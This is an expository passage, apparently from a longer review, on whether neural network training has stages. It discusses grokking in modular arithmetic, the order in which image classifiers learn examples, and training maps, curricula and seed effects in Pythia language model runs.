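Recent work has found several ways to make networks generalise earlier. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, emphasise the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights. The same update changes a network less when the network's weights are larger. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 117 and periodically rescaled its weights to keep their norm roughly constant. With a high enough learning rate, the network generalised quickly and consistently across seeds.

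They could also choose when the network generalised. After several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 made the network generalise, while raising it to 0.001 did not. But nearly all their networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly within about 1,000 steps, so a higher rate shortened the memorising stage without necessarily removing it.

Adding layer normalisation to the networks with a constant norm stopped them from generalising at all. They generalised again when Lyle and colleagues applied weight decay to the layer normalisation's scaling weights. Hu and colleagues had used layer normalisation to speed up learning on the same kind of task, so its effect depends on the rest of the set-up.

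Other changes to the update rule also help. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) presents one and describes an earlier one, Grokfast, which amplifies the slowly varying part of the gradient. For a simpler case, *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that a linear model trained with weight decay can overfit early, generalise badly for a long time and eventually reach an arbitrarily small error. It also shows that the training settings can lengthen or eliminate this delay.

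The size of the network can decide whether the stage occurs at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. They measured how long each size took to generalise, and how long it took to memorise an equally large set of random answers, which has no rule to learn. The time to memorise was roughly

12.1·e^(11.1f) epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through the training data and f is the information in the dataset divided by the network's estimated capacity. A network with twice the capacity it needs (f = 0.5) takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise the data, while one with ten times the capacity takes about 37.

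Small networks therefore memorise slowly and can learn the rule first, even when they have enough capacity to memorise everything. Larger ones memorise before they generalise. Over ten primes, the size at which memorising and generalising took equally long had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking became consistent, although grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted.

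Song and Ye called grokking consistent only if all ten seeds showed a delay. Below the smallest network size that met this standard, at least one seed showed no delay, though others might have. Song and Ye predicted from their measurements that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This boundary was approximate, since they still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, every size they tried had at least one seed without a delay.

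Networks can also learn sparse parity without a memorising stage. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), networks that learned a version with 20 bits instead of 40 reached 99% accuracy on the training and held-out examples at the same time.

### Two opposite orders

In in-context regression, some of the transformers of Carroll and colleagues approached ridge regression before turning to dMMSE, which relies on memorised tasks. This seems to be the opposite of the order in modular addition, but these transformers memorise the tasks behind the examples, while a modular addition network memorises individual examples that it sees again and again.

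| | Modular addition | In-context regression |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier solution | Memorised examples | Ridge regression |
| Later solution | General rule | Memorised tasks (dMMSE) |
| Training loss | Almost zero for both | Lower for the later one |
| Complexity | Lower for the later one | Higher for the later one |

Two measures of complexity support the last row for modular arithmetic. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 seeds. The average local learning coefficient (LLC) peaked after the networks had memorised their training examples, then fell as they generalised. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured complexity by how far they could compress a network without changing its loss much. Complexity rose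 as networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without weight decay or similar constraints stayed complex and never generalised.

The trade-off between loss and complexity that may explain transient ridge can't explain why memorising comes first here. If two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner should prefer the simpler one from the start. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to explain which solution is preferable in the end, and attribute the timing to the training process. Varma and colleagues' explanation for the timing is that networks memorise first because memorising is faster.

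The two cases involve different pairs of solutions, so this is not an order reversal. A single network could even go through both changes. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) gave transformers sequences of examples from tasks of the form ax + by modulo 29, where a and b define the task. They tested separately on new examples of familiar tasks and on new tasks. In a six-layer transformer trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and later fell. A network can therefore generalise beyond its training examples and still come to depend on its training tasks.

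If a network learned the rule for modular addition before memorising the training examples, the reversal would be hard to see in the accuracy curves. A network that has learned the rule also gets the training examples right, so high test accuracy can arrive with high training accuracy or after it, but not long before. The order of the two is therefore largely a result of how accuracy is measured. If a network switched from the rule to memorising, its test accuracy would fall after having been high.

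Varma and colleagues produced such a fall, which they called ungrokking, by taking a network that had already grokked and continuing to train it on a much smaller dataset. Its test accuracy dropped from perfect to poor. Their theory predicts a critical dataset size below which weight decay favours memorising, because memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size. At around the critical size, one network settled at a test accuracy of 83%, which suggests a mixture of memorising and applying the rule.

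Ungrokking shows that a network can move in either direction between the memorising and generalising solutions. But the network had memorised before it first learned the rule, so the change in data returned it to an earlier state. A cleaner test would start with one of Song and Ye's networks that generalised without delay but had enough capacity to memorise, then cut its training data below the critical size.

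## Image classifiers: a shared order of examples, and data on which it vanishes

Hu and colleagues found that all 40 of their CIFAR-100 runs followed a single path, but they derived that path from the weights alone, so it doesn't show whether the networks learned the same things along the way. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) instead recorded which images each network classified correctly at different points in training, to find out whether separate networks learn the images in the same order.

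### Agreement and accessibility

An image's agreement score is the share of networks that classify it correctly at a given epoch. If N networks have each trained for e epochs, then

agreement at epoch e = (number of networks that classify the image correctly) / N.

An image's accessibility score is its average agreement score over all measured epochs. An image that every network learns early has high agreement for most of training, so its accessibility score is high.

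Take three networks and four images, at an epoch when each network gets two images right:

| | Shared order | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Network A gets right | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Network B gets right | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Network C gets right | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Agreement for images 1 to 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |

Accuracy is 50% everywhere in the table, so only the agreement scores show the difference. If all three networks in the shared-order case got only image 1 right in the epoch before the one shown, and get images 1, 2 and 3 right in the epoch after it, the accessibility scores of the four images over the three epochs are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Ranking the images from highest to lowest score gives the order in which the networks learned them.

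If 27 networks with 50% accuracy learned independently, and no image were easier than another, about 95% of the images would have agreement scores between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance that all 27 networks would classify a particular image correctly would be 1 in 134 million. If the networks all classify the same images correctly, the distribution of scores instead has two peaks, at 0 and 1.

Two peaks at one epoch show only that the networks know the same images at that point. We can infer an order only if the peaks persist throughout training and networks rarely forget an image they have learned. Hacohen and colleagues found that both conditions hold. If every network knows the same 30% of the images at one epoch and the same 50% later, each must have learned the first 30% before the other 20%.

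### How much of the order networks share

The largest experiment trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on the roughly 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. At first, the agreement scores formed a single peak around chance. Within a few epochs they had split into peaks near 0 and 1, and images moved from the lower peak to the upper one as training continued. The networks also made the same mistakes, mostly giving an image the same wrong label.

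The accessibility scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another convolutional architecture, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and weaker one. AlexNet misclassified 45% of the test images, compared with 24% for ResNet-50.

Hacohen and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with AlexNet at epochs where the two had equal accuracy, and found that the networks mostly classified the same images correctly. After AlexNet stopped improving, ResNet-50 first learned the remaining images that AlexNet classified correctly, then learned new ones. The same was true of a convolutional network and a purely linear version of it, so the weaker network in each pair seems to follow the same order as the stronger one but stop earlier.

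Networks can share an order even when they train on different images. Hacohen and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained a group of networks on each part. The groups learned to recognise the same test images in almost exactly the same order.

These very high correlations are between averages over many networks, which hide much of the variation between single runs. Kwok, Anand and colleagues measured that variation in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), using 40 runs of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They ranked the images by several measures of difficulty, including average accuracy over training, which is essentially accessibility. Between one set of five runs and another, an image's rank changed by a median of 3–10% of the dataset (1,500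 to 5,000 places), depending on the measure. Harder images generally varied more from run to run.

Networks therefore don't learn individual images in a strictly invariant sequence, since two runs of the same network will learn many pairs of images in opposite orders. They still follow a looser partial order, learning the easiest images well before the hardest. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* reports a similar pattern outside vision.

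This 2026 paper compared two runs trained on different mixtures of data and found a correlation of 0.87 between the orders in which they learned 5,955 examples. The order varied more among examples learned late.

Architecture also has a systematic effect. Kwok and colleagues could tell a ResNet from a VGG, another convolutional architecture, using the difficulty scores of eight well-chosen images. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared 142 combinations of architecture and training method on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks learned the images in similar orders, especially within one family of architectures. Their orders were less similar to those of fully connected networks, which have no built-in filters for scanning an image.

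### Data and learners that break the order

Hacohen and colleagues constructed two artificial datasets to test whether any group of networks trained by gradient descent would share an order, whatever the data. In the first, each example consists of 3,072 random numbers with a variance of 1 and an average of 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other. The classes overlap almost completely on any single number, so a network has to combine many of them. One hundred fully connected networks learned this task, but their agreement scores resembled those of independent learners.

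The second dataset contained Gabor patches (striped images) in 12 partly overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. The agreement scores formed one broad peak, which moved towards 1 as the networks improved. Two peaks partly reappeared on the test images at the end of training, so there was little shared order, though perhaps some.

The shared order can vanish on real photographs too. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of 2,500 photographs of small mammals, the networks memorised all of them, but in different orders. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues, 2021) found clear agreement between five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. It measured agreement by dividing the number of images that all five networks got right by the number that at least one got right. The two studies used different datasets, architectures and measures.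 Both could be right, because networks can agree more often than chance without agreeing enough to produce two peaks.

If the images alone determined the order, every kind of learner should follow it. Hacohen and colleagues compared the networks with AdaBoost, a method that adds simple classifiers one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between AdaBoost's order and the networks' order was only 0.35. When AdaBoost used features from a trained image network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

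AdaBoost's simple classifiers were linear, but that can't fully explain why its order differed from the networks'. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between the orders in which linear and nonlinear networks learned examples. A more likely reason is that AdaBoost is designed to concentrate on hard examples. AdaBoost is only one alternative, and another non-neural method might come closer to the networks' order.

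The shared order seems to depend on both the networks and the data, since changing either can remove it. Hacohen and colleagues also found that the same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

### Why some images come first

The formula for deep linear networks given earlier assumes that the inputs vary equally in every direction, so the order depends on how inputs and outputs correlate. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Hacohen and Weinshall proved that, early in training, wide linear networks learn fastest along the directions in which the images vary most, whatever the labels are. At each step, the distance left to the best solution along a direction shrinks by a factor of

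1 − μLd,

where μ is the learning rate, L is the number of layers and d measures how much the images vary in that direction. If μLd is 0.1 for one direction and 0.01 for another, the network covers half the distance in about 7 steps along the first and 69 along the second. Images that it can classify from the strongest directions alone should therefore come first.

They tested this by whitening the images, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. Separate groups of linear networks then learned the images in much less similar orders. In nonlinear networks trained on CIFAR-10, whitening reduced the overall agreement between groups only a little, but the correlation among the 20% of images learned fastest fell by about half. The directions in which the images vary most therefore explain much of the early order, but something else must explain most of the rest. These directions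 may also help explain why the artificial classes of random numbers produced no shared order, since the examples within each of those classes vary equally in all directions.

Pliushch and colleagues looked for visible properties that make an image easy to learn. On the Pascal dataset of everyday photographs, networks tended to agree first on images with large objects and little clutter. On a dataset of textures, they tended to agree first on more complicated images, and on ImageNet they had a weak tendency to do the same. At least by these measures, then, networks do not always learn visually simple images first.

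### Imposing a different order

A curriculum can test whether networks have to learn in their usual order. Wu and colleagues ranked images by how reliably networks classify them without having trained on them. For the first 80% of training, they gave networks only the easiest fifth of the images, the hardest fifth or a random fifth. Starting with the easiest images left the usual order largely intact, and starting with a random fifth changed it somewhat more. Starting with the hardest images made the networks learn difficult images sooner. This is unsurprising, since they saw only those images for most of training, but it shows that changing which images networks see first can alter the order.

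Wu and colleagues tried 180 schedules for each of the three orderings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None was significantly better than ordinary training, and the best results were almost the same for every ordering. If networks had to train on easy images before they could learn hard ones, starting with the hard ones should have led to worse final results. However, many of the schedules brought in the full dataset early, so they may hardly have changed what the networks learned first.

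*Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) used a single, slower schedule, adding another fifth of CIFAR-10 every 20 epochs. The table gives ResNet-18's final test accuracy when the learning rate fell steadily throughout training and when it started high again at each stage.

| Order of the images | Learning rate falls throughout | Learning rate restarts |
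|---|---|---|
| All images from the start | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| Easiest first | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Random order, same schedule | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Hardest first | 79.9% | 86.4% |

Starting with the hardest images seems to hurt performance much less in the second column than in the first. The network could apparently learn the easy images late, as long as the learning rate was still high enough when they were introduced. With VGG-16, the differences between orderings were smaller.

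Starting with easy examples improved accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments when training was very short or when many labels were wrong. With 20% or 60% wrong labels, the best schedules left out the mislabelled images. Kommalage and colleagues found that after the first 20 epochs, a network trained on the easiest fifth of the examples reached 69.8% accuracy, while one trained on a random fifth reached 61.1%.

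The best training order can go from easy examples to hard ones and back to easy ones. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) describes a test that placed a distracting second image beside each CIFAR-10 image, or a blank space in the easy cases. Every network saw the same images once. The best results came from training first on easy images amounting to 35% of the training set, then on all the hard images, then on the remaining easy ones. This order beat both easy-first and hard-first training.

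### A shared order without stages

Even a perfectly shared order of images would not show that training has stages. If networks learned 50,000 images one at a time, all in the same order, every agreement score would be 0 or 1, and accuracy would rise in a straight line, with no point where one kind of behaviour gave way to another. Calling the first half the "easy stage" and the second half the "hard stage" would be the kind of labelling Brainerd warned against.

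In Hacohen and colleagues' experiments, the agreement score of a single image often jumped to 1 within an epoch. Different images jumped at different times, so these jumps don't form a stage in the network as a whole. A stage would require many images to change together, or the network to start classifying them in a new way.

Other evidence also fits gradual movement along a common path. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions at about 70 points in each run. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the differences between these predictions. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar architecture, but faster. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths. *An Analytical Characterization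 of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions to the task, not to any limit on what the networks can represent.

Networks can also give similar answers for different reasons. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) compares two training runs of a digit classifier that saw the data in different orders. To tell 2s from 7s, one first used the right-hand corner of the 7, and the other first used a spot near the top centre. Both learned to separate the digits, though the second mistook more 7s for 2s. If stages are defined by a network's internal method, this kind of difference might not show up in agreement scores.

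The closest thing to a stage in Hacohen and colleagues' results appeared in how the networks used labels. They trained 100 networks to sort the small mammals into five classes. Early in training, the only images on which all the networks agreed were ones they assigned to two of the classes, and their mistakes suggested that they were using fewer than five labels. Later they made finer distinctions, somewhat as deep linear networks separate animals from plants before they separate a canary from a salmon. But the networks started using the other labels gradually, so it would be hard to say where one stage ended and the next began.

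## Pythia language models: fifty runs and three curricula

Hu and colleagues' training maps divide a run into states using only statistics of the weights. The maps showed a single path for image networks and several routes for networks learning modular addition. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) drew such maps for fifty language model training runs to find out which of the two patterns they resemble.

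Pythia is a family of language models that the research organisation EleutherAI released so that others could study training. The original family had one run per size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and used about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. The training program saved 154 checkpoints per run: the starting weights, ten more by step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000.

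A new seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. The program shuffled whole documents before cutting the text into sequences of equal length, so runs with different seeds trained on different sequences. The larger models are also deeper, with 12 layers at 160 million parameters and 24 at 410 million, compared with 6 at the three smallest sizes.

Two of the fifty runs apparently also used different data. EleutherAI's official collection, *PolyPythias*, lists the original 14- and 31-million-parameter runs as trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. An anonymous note, Pythia Paths, traces the published results for those two runs to the same models.

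### What the fifty runs had in common

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight standard benchmarks. Models of every size did better than chance on four of them: easy science questions, another science test, everyday physics questions, and predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy began to improve around training step 1,000 at every size, and the ten runs of a given size ended with similar scores, with two exceptions.

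They also measured how often two runs of the same size chose the same answer, using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which the runs agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that it was high early on because all the models began with the same wrong answers. On a test with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. That doesn't have to mean that they learned to answer different questions. Two runs that both know the same half of the answers and guess the rest independently would agree on about the same share.

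To track what the models encode about language, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal signals. The seven tasks ranged from grammar to sentiment and topic. Accuracy rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then levelled off, except in the smallest models, where it later declined on some tasks.

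The probe results looked much the same at every model size. The average correlation between sizes was 0.99 for the probes' accuracy, 0.98 for how compactly the models encoded the information, and 0.94 for how much the encoding shifted between checkpoints. But these correlations compare the values for all tasks and checkpoints at once, and can be very high even when the order of learning differs. For example, one network might score 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 1 on skill A at five checkpoints and 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1 and 1 on skill B, while another has the same scores with the skills swapped. If a skill counts as learned once its score reaches 0.4, the networks learn the two skills in opposite orders, yet the correlation between their results is about 0.98.

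The seven tasks therefore share a period of rapid learning. Van der Wal and colleagues did not rank the tasks by when they emerged, so we can't tell from the results whether the models learned them in a fixed order.

### Five states in a row

For the training maps, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a separate hidden Markov model to each model size. They gave each one five states, because that number was close to the best at every size and made the maps easier to compare. In 48 of the 50 runs, the map was a straight line, meaning that the run went through all five states, numbered 0 to 4, without skipping one or going back.

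The table shows the average step at which the runs changed state, with the standard deviation across seeds. The 410-million-parameter row leaves out the two runs that did not follow the line.

| Weights | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
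| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The study's text places the second and third changes before step 10,000, which does not fit these averages. At the four smaller sizes, runs with different seeds changed state within a few thousand steps of one another. The eight regular runs at 410 million parameters went through the states in the same order but at very different speeds.

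The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training and their benchmark scores dropped sharply. Both runs entered state 2 early and never moved on to state 3. They jumped to state 4 instead and from there fell back to state 0.

This counts as both a skipped stage and a return to an earlier one, but these runs had broken down, so they don't show that a normal run can skip state 3. They resemble the children in Weisz and Zigler's review who moved up and down the sequence, most of whom had signs of neurological problems. Excluding runs only because their maps were unusual would be circular, but van der Wal and colleagues could also identify these two from their loss and final accuracy. The two breakdowns also don't establish that larger models are less stable. If two of the fifty runs broke down at random, both would involve models of the same size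 about 18% of the time.

The maps were of little use as an early warning. The two failed runs left the usual path long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from its map. With complete maps, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final performance at 410 million parameters, where the two failed runs account for most of that variation. It explained 41% at 70 million and 3% at 160 million. Because the times spent in the five states always add up to the whole run, they amount to four independent predictors, and four random predictors would explain about 44% of the variation among ten runs by chance. Neither of the two smaller sizes exceeded that figure, so the maps there don't show which runs ended up better.

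### What drift and a shared clock would produce

The straight lines are weaker evidence for stages than they look, because many statistics of a network's weights drift in one direction during training, and a hidden Markov model will divide such a drift into consecutive states. This may have happened with Hu and colleagues' image networks.

In the 14-million-parameter runs, the map seems to have divided a steady drift into roughly equal parts. After the short first state, the remaining four lasted about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. The probes' accuracy changed most before step 10,000, but the map has only one boundary in that period. At 410 million parameters, the statistics that best marked the normal move from state 2 to state 3 changed by only 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. In the failed runs, the leading statistics changed by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations at each abnormal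 move. The map seems better at detecting a breakdown than at finding natural divisions in a healthy run.

Van der Wal and colleagues write that they rescaled the statistics across seeds at each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would remove any drift that the seeds share. But ten runs changed state at nearly the same step, which could hardly have happened if the shared drift had been removed, so it was probably still in the data.

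Some of the drift is unrelated to what a model learns. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined the rows of Pythia's token table that correspond to no token. Training text never affects these rows. Weight decay only shrinks them at every step, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, so in the runs examined they ended up pointing in almost exactly their initial direction. These rows are a tiny part of the network, but weight decay also acts on many other weights.

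Every run also follows the same learning-rate schedule. The rate rises at the start, then falls, and according to Tang and colleagues it reaches its minimum at about step 115,000 in the version of the training code used for these seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that shifts in the models' linguistic encoding roughly followed this schedule, peaking when the initial rise ended, at around step 2,000. Similar timing across seeds may therefore come partly from the schedule. Training the same seeds with the learning rate falling earlier or later could test whether the timing of the state changes shifts too.

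Another measure of progress gives a different picture of the sizes. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated how much each training example moves a model towards its final weights,

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²,

where θₜ is the set of weights at step t and θ* is the final set. In most of the larger models, literary text helped more early in training and scientific and technical text helped more later. Several such changes came later in smaller models, whereas in the table above the 160-million runs change state before the 410-million ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because van der Wal and colleagues fitted each size separately and state 2 at one size need not correspond to state 2 at another. But they show that "the larger model develops faster" can be true or false depending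 on what defines a stage. Nishida and colleagues' measure also depends on its endpoint. When they measured progress towards step 30,000 instead of the final step in one model, the new ranking of examples had a correlation of −0.55 with the old one.

### The same text in four orders

Changing the seed only replaces one random data order with another. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested a much larger change. They cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models on the same samples in four orders, for 300 billion tokens each. One order was random. The other three sorted the samples from low to high by one of these scores:

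- Age of acquisition: the average age at which people learn the words in the sample.
- Word frequency: how common the words are on average.
- Verb variation: the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

They trained models with 14 to 410 million weights in all four orders, and a model with one billion weights only in random order and in order of verb variation.

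The three curricula order text differently from how a teacher would. Sorting by frequency starts with rare words. Words missing from the dictionaries get a score of zero, which pushes computer code and tables towards the start. Even so, low-scoring samples were generally easier for trained models to predict. The correlation between score and loss was 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for frequency and 0.62 for age of acquisition.

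Elgaar and Amiri then fitted one training map to the 14-million-parameter runs from all four orders together, with three seeds per order. The runs shared one sequence of five states. Frequency-sorted runs spent more time in the second phase, while runs sorted by age of acquisition or verb variation spent more time in the third. The researchers concluded that a curriculum changes how long a model stays in each phase and which data it trains on there, but does not create new phases.

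That would be an invariant sequence running at different speeds, as Piaget expected. But the objection about drift applies here too, since weights may drift in much the same direction whatever the order of the text. The method also favours shared states in other ways. Elgaar and Amiri used five states, following van der Wal and colleagues. Two statistical criteria also selected five for the joint data, but a feature that appears in only one of the four orders gets its own state only if that greatly improves the overall fit. Elgaar and Amiri also rescaled each statistic's trajectory before fitting. If they did this run by run, a run whose norm rose from 100 to 200 and one whose norm rose from 500 to 900 could look identical.

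A stricter test would fit the map to the random-order runs alone and measure how well it predicts the sorted runs, compared with a map that gives the sorted runs their own states. Van der Wal and colleagues ran a similar test across model sizes, using maps from smaller models to label the 410-million-parameter runs. They could still identify the two failures with the 31-, 70- or 160-million map, but the 14-million map worked poorly.

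Sorting the samples also changed when each source appeared in training. The frequency order put more code and programming questions early, more medical abstracts near the middle and more general web text late. Any effect of a curriculum could therefore come from the words, the subject matter or both. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source instead, so that the mix of sources stays constant.

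As a control, they trained a 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variation order in reverse. Its average benchmark accuracy was lower than with the normal order for most of training, and it did not show the normal order's late advantage. So the direction of sorting matters, at least in this run. The joint map did not include the reversed run, which would have been a good test of whether the sequence of states stays the same under the opposite curriculum.

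### A late decline that some models avoid

One change in these runs looks like a late stage, and it depends on both model size and data order. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and fell most in the smallest models. Researchers call this saturation and usually attribute it to an output layer that is too narrow. In the 14-million-parameter model, this layer turns 128 numbers into scores for about 50,000 tokens. Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 128 patterns, which are too few to represent all the predictions the model needs to make.

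Elgaar and Amiri tracked this through the singular values of the output layer, which measure the strengths of those patterns. They divided each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares p₁ to p_r, and calculated

H = Σ pᵢ log(r·pᵢ).

They call H the singular entropy but, unlike ordinary entropy, it is high when a few patterns dominate. If all 128 patterns are equally strong, H is 0. If one pattern has half the total strength and the other 127 share the rest equally, H is about 1.7.

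With random order, H rose sharply late in training in models with up to 160 million weights, and the loss stopped falling and rose. None of the three sorted orders produced this spike. In the reversed verb-variation run, H rose earlier and higher than with the normal order but ended well below its value with random order. At 410 million weights, the order made little difference. Models trained on only 10 to 60 billion tokens mostly showed no spike, so a shorter experiment would have missed it.

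If saturation counts as a stage, the small models trained in random order go through it, while those trained on sorted text largely avoid it. By Piaget's criterion, it is not part of an invariant sequence, because changing the environment removes it. Yet the joint map assigned the 14-million-parameter runs the same states regardless of the order of the training data. The map is based on statistics averaged over many weight matrices, so a collapse in the output layer may barely affect them.

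### Grammar tests point to a reversal

Models could have the same training map in every run and still learn their skills in different orders. Elgaar and Amiri have some evidence about skills from BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Random guessing would score 50%.

Two tests are especially informative. In one, the model should prefer "Anna saw the book that Tom wrote" to "Anna saw what Tom wrote the book". In the other, which tests quantifiers, it should prefer "No student read more than two books" to "No student read at least two books". The table shows the final accuracy in per cent for models trained on text in random order and for models trained on text sorted by verb variation.

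| Test | Order of the text | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" clauses | Random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| "What" clauses | Verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Quantifiers | Random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| Quantifiers | Verb variation | 31.4 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 86.6 |

At 31 million parameters, with a threshold of 60%, the random-order model ends training with only the quantifier skill of the two, while the verb-variation model ends with only the other. The same reversal appears at 14 and 70 million parameters with suitable thresholds. If neither skill needs the other, there is no reason for them to appear in a fixed order.

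These scores were measured at the end of training, so they don't show when each skill emerged. A small model that saturates may have learned a skill and then lost it. Elgaar and Amiri also singled out tests with large differences, and most of the pattern is gone by 160 million parameters. The other effects they report are just as uneven. Sorting by verb variation raised accuracy on causative verbs by 4 to 5 points on average, sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on the quantifier test by about 14 points, and sorting by age of acquisition had no consistent effect.

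### Starting weights or data order?

Since each of the fifty seeds changes both the starting weights and the data order, the differences between those runs can't be assigned to either. Separating them takes a grid of runs: for example, four sets of starting weights, each trained on the same four data orders. The time at which a skill emerges in a run with weights i and order j could then be written as

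T_ij = m + a_i + b_j + e_ij,

where m is the overall average, a_i is the effect of the weights, b_j is the effect of the data order and e_ij is whatever remains. For a question about sequence, the researcher would look at pairs of skills. If one skill came first under two of the data orders and second under the other two, whatever the starting weights, then data order would be responsible for the reversal. Some combinations also need repeat runs, to show how much a run varies when nothing is deliberately changed.

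EleutherAI released six additional 160-million-parameter runs that seem to provide part of this grid. According to the model card for *pythia-160m-seed1*, three vary only the data order and three vary only the starting weights. However, Tang and colleagues checked the released checkpoints and found that the starting weights do not vary in the second group.

At step 0, these three models had new random weights. Their distance from the original Pythia weights was about √2 times the length of the weight vector, as expected for independent random weights, which are almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. But at step 1, their weights were identical to the original model's, so something had apparently reset them. The data order was also the original one, so the three runs are near-repeats of a single run.

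They are not perfect repeats, because the training program maintains running averages of past gradients, and these apparently still included a first gradient calculated from the discarded weights. By the end of training, this small disturbance had moved the models' weights about as far from the original's as a different data order did. The distance between final weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a factor matters.

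The other three runs do share the original starting weights and differ in data order, although the orders are not the documented ones. Tang and colleagues established this by checking which rare tokens each model had not yet seen at early checkpoints, since different data orders leave different tokens unseen. The mismatch also rules out a comparison between the run with data order 1 and the ordinary run with seed 1, which, according to the documentation, share a data order and differ in starting weights.

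So the released 160-million-parameter runs can show the effect of data order alone, but not of starting weights alone. This changes how to read a result from Nishida and colleagues, who used both groups of runs. They reported that their pattern of influential data was highly consistent when only the starting weights varied, and somewhat less so when the data order varied. The data-order comparison still stands, but the starting-weights comparison was really between near-repeats, so its consistency is not evidence about the effect of starting weights.

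Tang and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models with different starting weights on the original data order. They also retrained the original model with the same seeds and version of the code, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. On their similarity test, this copy was only about as close to the original as a model trained with a different data order, apparently because small rounding differences built up.

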